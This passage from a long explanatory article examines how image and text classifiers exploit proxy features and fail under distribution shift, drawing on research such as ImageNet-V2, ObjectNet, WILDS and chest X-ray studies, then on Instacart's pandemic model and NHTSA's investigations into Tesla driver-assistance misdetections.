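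Unfamiliar backgrounds only partly explain the errors at new sites. When the team cropped each picture to a box around the animal, the error rates fell to 8% at familiar sites and 20% at new ones. A box still contains some background, and sites also differ in lighting, cameras and viewing angles.

"Recognition in Terra Incognita" also reports the labels that a commercial service, Clarifai, gave to three pictures of cows. It labelled a cow in a pasture "cow" with a score of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water" (0.98) and "beach" (0.97) but no animal. Three pictures can't show how often this happens, but the beach picture shows that a list of correct, high-scoring labels can leave out the main subject.

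A more direct way to measure the effect of a background is to replace it. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted ImageNet images into nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds and fish, then cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other images. Pasting can itself cause errors, so they compared two sets of pasted images. One set used backgrounds from the same class, so a fish might get the background of another fish picture, while the other used backgrounds from randomly chosen classes.

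Networks trained on the full ImageNet collection did 6 to 14 percentage points worse with random backgrounds. For networks trained only on images from the nine classes, the gap was 13 to 22 points. The team couldn't explain why training on the full collection reduced the dependence on backgrounds. Networks trained on backgrounds alone, with the objects removed, were right about 40% to 50% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

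For 87.5% of the objects, the researchers found at least one background that made a network give the background's class instead of the object's. They searched for the worst background for each object, so the figure doesn't measure how often ordinary photographs would mislead the network. Few of the original backgrounds caused an error, but the network needed the background to classify about 35% of the images correctly. Training a network on images with random backgrounds made it depend much less on the background, but also made it less accurate on the original photographs.

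More accurate networks tended to be less affected by changed backgrounds, so the 2020 figures may overstate the problem in current systems. But these networks also made more use of matching backgrounds, so accuracy alone can't show that a system has stopped using backgrounds.

### Chest X-rays and the hospital they came from

In medicine, a proxy can make a system look ready for use when it isn't. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images were labelled as pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the other two sources.

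A network trained to detect pneumonia on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.931 on new images from those two sources, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen image with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A rule that ignored the lungs and scored every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image reached an AUC of 0.861. The rule worked because Mount Sinai supplied about 91% of the pneumonia images from the two sources but only about 20% of the images without pneumonia. The network's own results also suggest that knowing the hospital raised its score. When it was tested on images from one source at a time, where that knowledge was no help, its AUC was 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH.

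Another network correctly identified the source of 99.95% of the NIH X-rays and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai X-rays. This shows that the images contain the information, but not that the pneumonia network used it. To investigate the cause, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. When one hospital's pneumonia rate was about ten times the other's, performance improved on new images from those two hospitals but not on images from Indiana. The Indiana results are fairly imprecise because that collection had only 39 images with pneumonia.

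The problem recurred in a more extreme form during the pandemic, when several teams trained systems to detect COVID-19 on positive X-rays from one collection and negative X-rays from another. Any consistent difference between the collections therefore also separated positive from negative X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a system with 408 positive images, mostly from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. It lost half its predictive performance on X-rays from other sources.

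The researchers expected fewer problems when the positive and negative images came from a single region of Spain, but a network trained on those images also did badly on images from other sources. Simpler models did no better. Results also didn't improve when the researchers counted only X-rays in which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, which made it less likely that the poor results came from the collections defining the disease differently.

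### Things that appear together and what they mean

"Context" means two things in these cases. One is co-occurrence, or what usually appears together, such as cows and grass. The other is what the situation means: how the things in it relate, what happened before, and what that implies for the label. This distinction explains why these experiments seem to contradict the public cases. The cow classifier fails because it relies on the surroundings, whereas critics of the moon and crisp-packet errors complain that the software ignored them.

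A classifier can rely heavily on which things tend to appear together without representing the situation in the image. Grass raises the score for "cow" whether the cow is standing on it, appears on a billboard in the field or isn't there. Geirhos and colleagues mention a network that labelled a green, hilly landscape without any animals as a herd of grazing sheep. A person also expects sheep there but can see that there are none.

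Co-occurrence can contribute to errors that people blame on missing context. Traffic lights often appear as small bright discs above a road, and so does a low moon. If a classifier had learned to associate traffic lights with road and sky, that background would raise the moon's score for "traffic light". Evidence that the disc isn't getting closer as the car moves, and that there is no junction ahead, would correct the mistake. A wider camera view might only add more features that co-occur with traffic lights.

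Text classifiers can also rely on proxies. Colour words in a discussion of chess, or features of a dialect, can serve as proxies for hate speech, and predictable wording can serve as a proxy for machine authorship. Similarly, a recommendation system can use a person's purchases as a proxy for pregnancy. Each cue may be useful on average but wrong about a particular person.

Using co-occurrence isn't a mistake in itself. People recognise objects faster in their usual surroundings, as Geirhos and colleagues note, but cope much better than networks when those surroundings are missing. Whether a feature counts as a proxy depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts* points out that water is a proxy if the task is to identify a bird by its appearance, but a relevant feature if it is to classify the bird's habitat.

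### How to test for a proxy

Geirhos and colleagues retell an anecdote about rats that seemed to find their way through a maze using subtle differences in colour, although rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and their apparent ability disappeared when the experimenters controlled for smell. Researchers can test a classifier in the same way by changing the suspected feature, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the label or score changes.

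DeGrave and colleagues followed this procedure with their COVID-19 system.

1. They used heat maps to find the parts of each X-ray that influenced the score most. These often included the markers that radiographers add to show the left or right side of the body, which had different styles in the two collections.
2. They swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The marker style that was more common in positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the other style lowered them.
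3. They swapped random patches of the same size as a control. These changed the score significantly less, so the effect didn't come merely from editing the image.

Moving the shoulder region to the top edge of an X-ray also raised the predicted odds of the disease. The patients' positions differed between the collections for reasons unrelated to the disease.

The control matters because an edited image may be strange in other ways. Xiao and colleagues describe an insect that a network recognised in the original photograph but not when they cut it out and put it on black. The black background removes the misleading cues, but it is also unlike most training photographs. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) uses three neutral backgrounds for its cut-out objects: black, white and random noise. If a network does badly on only one of them, the cause is probably that background rather than the lack of a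 familiar scene.

Other kinds of evidence are weaker. A heat map shows where the influential pixels are, but not what the network extracts from them. Poor results in a new place show that something has changed, but it might be the lighting, the camera or the mix of cases. Good results in a new place don't rule out a proxy either. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could detect a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both their datasets. If either feature is linked to COVID-19 in both datasets, a system can rely on it and still do well when tested on the second.

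For a school gun detector, the vendor could take the frame that set off the alarm, edit out the crisp packet without changing the hand's position, and run the software again. It could then restore the packet and change the hand's position. This would test the inspector general's explanation that the hand's position and movement caused the alert, although a single frame could test only the position. People outside the company would need access to the software to run this test. Anyone can test a public chatbot or text detector by submitting two versions of an input that differ in one feature, but a chatbot's answers can vary between attempts, so a fair comparison needs several runs of each version.

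## Distribution shift: when use differs from training

A proxy feature can go unnoticed for as long as new inputs resemble the training data. Distribution shift means that they no longer do. The "distribution" is the joint distribution of inputs and labels, $P(x, y)$, which gives the frequency of every combination of an input $x$ and its right label $y$. A shift has occurred if

$$P_{\text{train}}(x, y) \neq P_{\text{use}}(x, y)$$

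### Three kinds of shift

The joint distribution factorises in two ways, and researchers classify shifts by the factor that changes:

$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$$

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, $P(x)$, changes but the right label for any given input stays the same. For example, an app that reads expense receipts might learn from flat, clean scans and then receive phone pictures of crumpled ones. Crumpling a receipt doesn't change the amount on it, but the training data had few pictures like these. Glare and fog on a road also cause covariate shift. Such shifts do no harm if the classifier has learned a rule that also works for the new inputs.

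In label shift, the frequency of the labels $P(y)$ changes, while the distribution of inputs for each label stays the same. Suppose a clinic's app estimates the chance of flu from a patient's symptoms, and it was trained on records from a January when 40% of patients had flu. For one set of symptoms it gives a well-calibrated score of 80%. These symptoms therefore raise the odds of flu from 2 to 3 to 4 to 1, a factor of six. In July only 4% of patients have flu, which is odds of 1 to 24. The same symptoms raise those odds to 1 to 4, or a 20% chance, but the app still displays 80%.

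In concept shift, the relationship between inputs and labels, $P(y \mid x)$, changes. For example, a product-review classifier may have learned from texts in which "sick" meant ill or disgusting. When customers start to use the word as praise, the correct label for the same sentence, "these trainers are sick", changes from negative to positive.

Real shifts often combine these types. A shop that opens a branch abroad gets different customers, a different rate of theft and gestures with different meanings.

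### New photographs of the same things

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to build a new test set without a distribution shift by repeating the procedure behind ImageNet's original test images as closely as they could. They took candidate images from the same photo-sharing site, Flickr, and from a similar period, then paid crowd workers to pick out the pictures that showed each category. The new test set, ImageNet-V2, has 10,000 images, ten per category.

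"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" (2019) tested existing image classifiers on 10,000 new images, collected by closely following the process used for the original ImageNet test set. Accuracy was still 11 to 14 percentage points lower than on the original images. The best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Chance variation in which images were sampled explains only about one point of the drop.

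The drop is unlikely to have come from researchers tuning their models to the original test images over the years. If it had, the newest models should have lost the most, but they lost slightly less than older ones. Each extra point on the original test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one. This doesn't rule out an effect of tuning that was the same for every model.

Recht and colleagues think the main cause was a small, unintended shift in how people chose the images. They built three test sets from the same pool of candidates, all with correct labels, that differed in how often workers had selected the images for their category. Models scored 2 points higher than on the original test when the average selection rate was 93%, 3 points lower when it was 85%, and 12 points lower when it was 73%, the set that became ImageNet-V2. The choice of images therefore strongly affects accuracy,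 but the selection rate alone can't explain why models did better on the original images, which workers selected only 71% of the time.

*ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) deliberately avoided the usual ways people photograph objects for sharing online, whereas ImageNet-V2 was meant to change nothing about ImageNet. Photographs shared online usually show a chair upright, from a familiar angle and in a room where chairs belong. For *ObjectNet*, crowd workers photographed objects in their own homes, and a phone app randomly assigned them one of four rooms, one of 50 object orientations and one of three camera angles. The 50,000 images cover 313 kinds of household object, 113 of which are also ImageNet categories.

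On those 113 categories, six networks from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet. The gap in accuracy between the best and worst conditions was about 15 points for rooms, 15 for camera angles and 20 for orientations. When the team counted only the favourable conditions, accuracy mostly returned to its usual level. Seven people named the objects in the images correctly about 95% of the time, a result Barbu and colleagues call preliminary.

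Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, objected that many of these pictures contain several objects, while the networks were trained on pictures that often show one. He drew boxes around the intended objects and tested six networks on the boxed areas alone. Accuracy was 20 to 30 points higher than in his own tests on the full pictures. For bananas, it rose from 27% to 70%. His full-picture results were lower than the published ones, so he estimated that using boxes recovers only 10 to 15 points of the published drop. Even a gain of 30 points would leave a gap of at least 15.

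### Hospitals, wheat fields and reviewers

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice. Some have test data from new places or people, while others measure how well a model does on the group for which it performs worst.

| Task | What differs | Comparison result | Result under shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find tumours in tissue slides | New hospital | 93.2% | 70.3% |
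| Find heads of wheat in photographs | New region | 63.3% | 49.6% |
| Complete method and class names in code | New software projects | 75.4% | 67.9% |
| Predict stars from a product review | New reviewers: average against 10th percentile | 71.9% | 53.8% |
| Detect toxic comments | Average against worst group | 92.2% | 56.0% |

Choosing a result for comparison is difficult. The wheat photographs used for training came from Europe, and those used for testing came from North America. If wheat grows more densely in the North American fields, the heads are harder for any model to find, and comparing results between the two regions would wrongly attribute the whole difference to the shift. Koh and colleagues therefore trained another network on photographs from both regions and tested it on the same North American fields. It scored 14 points higher than the network trained only on European photographs,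 and harder photographs can't explain that gap because both networks were tested on the same fields. The tumour figures lack this control, because the two results come from different hospitals. They also varied considerably between training runs.

Koh and colleagues chose only datasets with large performance drops for WILDS, so it doesn't show how often a shift hurts performance. They left out datasets with real shifts but no appreciable drop, including one on recognising objects in driving scenes from different locations. They also tested three training methods designed for shifts. These helped with the toxic comments, where the best method raised the worst group's accuracy from 56% to 70%, but helped little or not at all elsewhere.

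### Scores of newer models

Newer classifiers can lose less accuracy on ImageNet-V2. *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?* (2025) lists a specialised image classifier, Model Soups ViT-G, with 90.9% on ImageNet and 84.2% on ImageNet-V2. The line that Recht and colleagues fitted to the models of 2019 would have put it at about 81%. The 2025 paper also found that general models such as GPT-4o, which take both images and text, were less accurate than the specialists but held up well under natural shifts. Models this large learn from vast collections of web images, so it is harder to say which test images are new to them.

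The strongest models of autumn 2026 still show gaps on a different kind of test. *AdaLoop* (2026) used 24 types of visual puzzle, such as jigsaws, folding and counting points, with one set it calls in-distribution and another it calls out-of-distribution. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 92.6% of the first set and 80.6% of the second. Google's Gemini 4 Argon solved 87.6% and 73.0%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 71.3% and 48.7%. These models had no special training on either set, so the second may just be harder, a problem Koh and colleagues controlled for with the wheat. The puzzle results are also weak evidence of how models handle photographs of household objects.

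### Scores become less trustworthy as the shift grows

A drop in accuracy does less harm if confidence scores drop too, because the operator's threshold then stops many of the new errors and users have some warning of the rest. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues tested whether scores drop with accuracy in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then distorted the test images in 16 ways, including blur, at five strengths each.

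Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortion grew. Scores that had matched accuracy on ordinary images became too high. In a hypothetical example, a classifier is right 95% of the time on clear images, with an average score of 95%. On blurred images, its accuracy falls to 60% but its average score falls only to 85%. It now makes eight times as many errors, and many of them will still score above a threshold of 80%.

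Temperature scaling, which had worked well for Guo and colleagues, gave a low expected calibration error (ECE) on slightly distorted images, but the error increased significantly with stronger distortion. The scaled scores were still better calibrated than the raw ones.

Ensembles, which average the scores of several separately trained networks, did best under strong distortion. Five networks were enough to get most of the benefit, and doubling the number of filters in a single network did not help. Ovadia and colleagues also tested networks trained on handwritten digits on images from a dataset with no digits, and most of the methods still produced high scores.

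Software generated these distortions, and Koh and colleagues warn that a model can handle such changes well but still do badly on another dataset. The experiment is therefore evidence that calibration on familiar data doesn't guarantee calibration elsewhere, but weaker evidence of how far off a particular product's scores will be.

### Empty shelves in the spring of 2020

The pandemic caused a large shift within days. Instacart, an American grocery delivery company, sends shoppers into other companies' stores, so it has no exact record of what is on the shelves. Its model estimates the probability that a shopper will find a given item in a given store. It learns from earlier visits, when shoppers marked items as "found" or "not found".

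Vanian (2020), in *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic*, reported for Fortune that Instacart's predictions became increasingly inaccurate from mid-March. A metric Instacart used to evaluate them dropped from 93% to 61%. Vanian describes the metric as a measure of how many items shoppers find at a store but gives no formula, so 61% may not be the share of predictions that were correct.

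Customers had started to stockpile toilet paper, wipes, hand sanitiser, eggs and cheese. Instacart's *Building an Essential Service During a Pandemic* reports that orders rose 500% over a year. Instacart later wrote that broken supply chains and labour shortages also made stocks fluctuate rapidly. The gap between predicted and actual availability widened, and more customers cancelled orders because items were out of stock.

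All three kinds of shift were probably involved. Customers ordered different things, empty shelves became more common, and an item found on every visit last month was no longer sure to be there today. The model used only shopping records, so it lacked the explanation that people could get from the news.

Instacart's first fix was to train on up to ten days of data instead of several weeks. A simple average shows why this helps, although the real model is more complicated. Suppose shoppers find toilet paper on 95% of visits until panic buying cuts this to 20%.

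| Days since the change | Actual rate | Average of last 40 days | Average of last 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 5 | 20% | 86% | 58% |
| 10 | 20% | 76% | 20% |

The shorter window adapts faster but contains fewer visits, so its estimates are less reliable for rarely bought items. Instacart also updated its predictions every hour instead of every three and retuned the model's settings. By June the metric had recovered to about 85%. The company reported these figures itself, but it admitted that the model was still worse than before the pandemic.

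Instacart also describes a fix that needs no retraining. Customers can order an item only if its predicted chance of being in stock meets a threshold. A high threshold hides some items that are on the shelf, while a low one disappoints more customers. When conditions change suddenly, staff can adjust the thresholds by store, region or type of product while the model adapts.

Instacart later replaced the model with one that has three parts, which it describes in a separate account. The first part estimates an item's usual availability from 7 to 180 days of data. The second estimates recent departures from that pattern, and the third uses the latest observations, such as a shopper's report from an hour ago that the shelf was empty. Only about 1% of items have reports recent enough for the third part. For the rest, the predictions still depend on today resembling some earlier period.

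### When a proxy stops working

A shift is particularly harmful when it breaks the link between a proxy and the label. Murali and colleagues write this as a change in a single factor. If $s$ is the proxy and $y$ the label,

$$P_{\text{train}}(s \mid y) \neq P_{\text{train}}(s) \qquad \text{but} \qquad P_{\text{use}}(s \mid y) = P_{\text{use}}(s)$$

In training, the label makes some values of the proxy more likely, but in use the proxy is independent of the label. Everything else stays the same, including what the objects look like.

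A classifier that identifies cows by grass works as long as the cows stay on grass, and one that identifies them by shape still works on a beach. Errors can arise when a classifier relies on context and that context changes. ObjectNet deliberately creates this combination by showing objects in random rooms and from random angles, which breaks links that hold in most photographs.

Whether a broken link matters also depends on the model's design. Murali and colleagues give the example of sorting digits into odd and even. In training, every even digit has a white patch in the bottom left corner and every odd digit has one in the bottom right, but in use the patch is in a random place. A network that can represent position learns to rely on the patch and then fails, but one that processes each piece of the image separately and ignores its position can't use this proxy, so the shift doesn't harm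 its performance.

Removing all context from the input would prevent some of these failures but cause others. Borji gives the example of a keyboard, which usually sits next to a monitor. A model that relies on the monitor may miss a keyboard on its own, but much of the success of image networks comes from using such surroundings.

### Ordinary inputs that are ambiguous

Some confident errors occur without any distribution shift. A photograph of a clear liquid in a plain glass could show water or vodka. Suppose that in both training and use, 90% of such glasses contain water. The best possible classifier labels all of them "water" with a score of 90%. It is confidently wrong about every glass of vodka, even though it is perfectly calibrated and was trained on thousands of similar pictures.

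Ovadia and colleagues distinguish this kind of uncertainty, which they call aleatoric, from epistemic uncertainty, which more training data can reduce. A photograph that included the bottle would probably help here, as would a note that the glass was on a child's lunch tray, but another million photographs of glasses wouldn't. With a shift, the input often contains enough information, as a crumpled receipt usually does, and the classifier instead needs examples of the new kind.

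To tell ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones, a developer can look for similar cases in the training data. An input is ambiguous if there are many such cases with different correct labels, and unfamiliar if there are hardly any. Human performance is another clue. In a small test by Recht and colleagues, people did about as well on new CIFAR-10 images as on the original ones, including the images that were hardest for models, which suggests that the images contained enough information to classify them. But Borji found ObjectNet images that people also struggle with, such as one of a pet-food container that they could identify only by reading its label.

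An input can be both unfamiliar and ambiguous. A badly blurred face from a shop camera may be unlike the training photographs and lack the detail needed to tell two people apart. Adding blurred images to the training data could teach the software to give such faces lower scores, but couldn't restore the missing detail.

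## Tesla driver assistance: the moon, the trailer and poor visibility

A car's cameras constantly record unfamiliar and ambiguous scenes, and mislabelling one can change the car's speed within seconds. Tesla's Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a distance from the vehicle ahead. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) also turns at junctions and responds to traffic lights. Tesla now calls it FSD (Supervised), because the driver must watch the road at all times and remains responsible for the car.

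The public cases involve three different failures. The software may detect an object that isn't there, miss a real one, or keep operating without detecting that its cameras no longer have a clear view.

### From camera frames to the brakes

Driver-assistance software starts by detecting objects, although newer systems merge several steps in one neural network. It takes the latest camera frames and returns labels with scores, such as "traffic light, yellow". A single frame gives little information about scale. The moon appears about half a degree wide, as does a 30 cm traffic-light lens about 33 metres away. Knowing the distance would distinguish the two, but one way to estimate distance from an image is to compare an object's apparent size with its usual size, which requires the right label.

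Tracking over several frames adds movement. Suppose a car drives at 90 km/h towards a light that hangs 3.6 metres higher than its camera.

| Time | Distance to the light | Apparent width | Angle above the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 100 m | 0.17° | 2.1° |
| 1 s | 75 m | 0.23° | 2.7° |
| 2 s | 50 m | 0.34° | 4.1° |
| 3 s | 25 m | 0.69° | 8.2° |

The moon stays half a degree wide and at the same height. If $\theta$ is the apparent width of a fixed object ahead, the time until the car reaches it is roughly

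$$\tau = \frac{\theta}{d\theta/dt}$$

This gives four seconds for the light at 100 metres. The moon's width doesn't grow, so $\tau$ is infinite. A real traffic light far enough away to show almost no growth would look much smaller than the moon, so a second or two of tracking should be enough to tell them apart.

A map can show whether there is a junction ahead. Suppose a detection multiplies the odds of a real traffic light by 1,000. If the odds were even beforehand, as they might be near a mapped junction, a light is now almost certain. On a motorway where the chance was one in 100,000, the same detection raises it to only about 1%. But maps go out of date and roadworks bring temporary lights, so a car that ignored every unmapped light would sometimes run a real red light.

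The software then has to plan a response. If $p$ is the probability that the light is real, slowing down makes sense when

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

where $C_{\text{false}}$ is the cost of slowing for nothing and $C_{\text{miss}}$ is the cost of ignoring a real light. If ignoring a light is 20 times as bad, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%. A car that slows for the moon may therefore have given it quite a low score.

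Drivers are the last check on the software and can supply the context it lacks, but only if they can tell what the car is about to do and have time to stop it.

Outsiders rarely get the records they would need to find which step failed. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requested such records from Tesla in a 2025 letter, *Information Request ID PE25012-01*. For each crash, NHTSA asked for a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first traffic violation. The timeline should cover how the system classified each signal, whether the classification was accurate, whether it conflicted with map data, what response the system planned and what it showed the driver.

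### False objects: the moon, a lorry and a Burger King sign

No such timeline has been published for the moon case. The driver who posted the video in July 2021 wrote that the car "wanted to keep slowing down", according to the AI Incident Database. Levin reports in the Business Insider article *Tesla's Full Self-Driving tech keeps getting fooled by the moon* that the clip shows the car on a highway, repeatedly mistaking the moon for a traffic light. He also mentions another owner's video of the same error, which makes a fault in one particular car less likely.

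Levin points out that the moon was unusually yellow and low in the sky. Jalopnik's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving Feature Mistakes Moon For Yellow Traffic Light* (2021) also suggests that this probably contributed. The explanation is plausible, but both articles infer it from the video, and neither quotes Tesla's account. The repeated yellow lights on the screen suggest that tracking didn't permanently rule out the moon, but tracking may not have been at fault, because a detector can also produce a new false object each time the software discards the last one.

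Another of Levin's examples is a clip of a Tesla behind a lorry carrying traffic lights. The lights are real, so the label is right, but they move with the lorry. A fixed light would get closer at the car's own speed, so the tracking test that excludes the moon would exclude these too.

That test doesn't help with a billboard, which stands as still as a real stop sign. In April 2021 an owner reported that his car always stopped completely at the same spot in the middle of a road. His video shows the car mistaking a picture of a stop sign on a billboard for a real one. The edges of the billboard, or a map with no junction at that spot, would be useful context here.

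In another video, from 2020, a car starts to slow for a Burger King sign on a 40 mph road and then carries on. The later frames presumably had enough detail to correct the label. This is how the chain should work, although the delay might have been a problem for a driver close behind.

At the time, the traffic-light feature was still in beta and owners had to switch it on themselves, and Tesla didn't claim that it was perfect. Levin adds that it is arguably safer for a Tesla to recognise too many lights and stop signs than too few. That is true up to a point, but sudden braking on a fast road is also dangerous. By May 2022, NHTSA (2022) had received 758 reports of unexpected braking in Tesla's 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y cars. Those reports don't establish what the cars had detected, if anything, so they are not a count of misclassified objects.

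Falsely detected objects could now also affect people who are driving manually. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving will now overtake manual driving to avoid disaster* (2026) describes an update that lets FSD take over from the driver if it predicts an imminent collision that emergency braking may not prevent. Tesla has not published how the feature will handle false positives.

### Real red lights

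Misreading a real signal is usually more dangerous than inventing one. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into traffic violations by cars using FSD. Its *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, which involved 14 crashes or fires and 23 injuries. In six of the crashes, a Tesla ran a red light and hit other vehicles. Other drivers complained that FSD showed the wrong signal on the screen, turned into oncoming lanes or went straight on from a turn-only lane.

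At least some of the cars stopped completely before driving into the junction. The software may therefore have detected the red light and then misread a change in it, matched the car to another lane's signal, or planned the wrong response to a correctly read signal. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests that its layout or map data played a part. NHTSA understands that Tesla has since acted to address the problem there. A description of the fix would be good evidence of which step failed.

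Some of these behaviours had come up before, in a February 2023 recall of cars with FSD Beta, which could go straight on from a turn-only lane or pass a stop sign without stopping completely (NHTSA, 2024).

Tesla didn't immediately respond to a request for comment on the new inquiry, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Faces Another Federal Safety Probe* (2025). By December NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports from manufacturers and four media reports. In the latest known filing, *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026), NHTSA gave Tesla until 23 February to answer most of the questions. Tesla had searched its records for words that might describe a traffic violation, and most of the results it had to check by hand were unrelated. It still had 8,313 to review, at about 300 a day, and expected to ask for more time. The inquiry was then at the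 first stage, a preliminary evaluation.

### A missed object: the trailer near Williston

On 7 May 2016 a Tesla Model S with Autopilot switched on drove into the side of a lorry's trailer that was crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. Tesla gave the best-known explanation in a blog post that June. It wrote that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the white side of the trailer against a brightly lit sky, so on this account the problem was an ambiguous picture.

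The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major transport accidents, concluded in 2017 that Tesla had not designed the car's systems to identify a lorry crossing its path, and that they did not identify this one. The automatic emergency braking was meant to reduce the harm from front-to-rear collisions, where the vehicle ahead is travelling in the same direction. The systems might therefore have missed the trailer even if it had been dark and the sky grey.

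The car had a radar as well as a camera. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote after the crash that the radar ignored anything that looked like an overhead road sign, to avoid false braking. If the high side of the trailer looked like such a sign to the radar, this filter contributed to the car's failure to detect the trailer.

The NTSB also attributed the crash to the lorry driver's failure to give way and to the Tesla driver's inattention, which resulted from relying too much on the automation. Tesla's design had allowed him to stop paying attention for long periods.

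### Glare, fog and dust

Poor visibility can also cause detection to fail. An object detector that misses a car in fog returns no box, just as it would on an empty road. If nothing else in the system registers the poor visibility, the planning software may keep the car moving as though the lane were clear.

Tesla's FSD has a separate system to detect degraded visibility and warn the driver. NHTSA began to investigate it in October 2024, after four crashes. In March 2026 it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. By then it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes it reviewed, the system either didn't detect common conditions that impaired its view or gave no warning until just before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more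 crashes in similar conditions. In each of those, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

A late warning may be almost useless. At 100 km/h, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels about 42 metres before touching the brake, then needs roughly another 55 metres to stop on a dry road. A warning one second before impact comes when the obstacle is 28 metres away.

NHTSA's later questions suggest that the visibility system is itself a classifier. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, NHTSA asks for the thresholds, training data and error counts for two versions, Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker. It also asks how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust each dataset contains. The visibility classifier is supposed to recognise such covariate shifts, but it can also make confident errors by treating a badly obscured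 view as clear.

A visibility system that is too sensitive will alert drivers every time the sun is low, and they may learn to ignore it. In its letter, NHTSA asks Tesla about changes meant to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes caused more missed detections. It also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. Tesla may have wanted fewer nuisance alarms, but its reasons aren't public.

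Tesla began developing an update to the visibility system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash itself. It told the agency that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it, which doesn't mean it would have prevented them. In March 2026 NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

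In April 2025 Tesla also claimed that a breakthrough in "direct photon-counting" eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare. The name suggests that the software uses readings directly from the camera sensor, before the usual image processing. This could recover detail that processing discards, but not light that fog or dust blocked before it reached the camera.

Tesla's public statements have been more confident than its answers to the regulator. The July letter quotes a Tesla post that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions" and a Musk post that it "can operate in all conditions". NHTSA asks whether these and similar statements match what the system can do, because the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions were beyond the system's abilities.

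Tesla's answers were due by 12 August 2026. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the investigation as current in October. The investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles, and NHTSA's opening document for the engineering analysis adds six incidents for review. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, so the true number may be higher. Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* found that nearly all of the 55 documents on NHTSA's page for the inquiry were fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction.

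### Cameras alone, or radar and lidar too

Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021 and now relies on cameras alone. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes Musk's explanation that vision had become so good that radar reduced the signal-to-noise ratio. He also argued that people drive with eyes and a brain, so cameras and neural networks should be able to do the same.

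Jalopnik replies that a car should use any sensor that outperforms human eyes, and that poor visibility has little effect on radar or lidar. This is a good argument for radar, which measures distance and speed directly using radio waves that pass through fog and dust. It overstates the case for lidar, because fog and dust also scatter the laser light that lidar uses to measure distance. In clear air, however, lidar could have helped distinguish the moon from a traffic light, since a traffic light 33 metres away returns an echo and the moon doesn't.

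Musk's objection still has some merit, because adding a second sensor doesn't automatically reduce both missed obstacles and false detections. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss 5% of obstacles and each falsely detect one in 1% of empty scenes, and their errors are independent.

| Rule | Missed obstacles | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 5% | 1% |
| Brake if either reports an obstacle | 0.25% | 1.99% |
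| Brake only if both do | 9.75% | 0.01% |

A better system would give each sensor more weight in the conditions where it works well. In fog, it would rely more on the radar, but the software must first recognise the fog. Radar also doesn't help if the software discards the relevant echo, as happened in the Williston crash.

Tesla has given NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers particularly relevant to the limits of a vision-only system. Its contents aren't public, and the title alone is weak evidence of what Tesla's engineers concluded. According to the Swedish news article *Teslas robottaxi under lupp* (Dagens PS), Musk has acknowledged at least one limit of cameras, writing that small animals on dark roads are particularly hard to identify.

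### Tesla's safety figures

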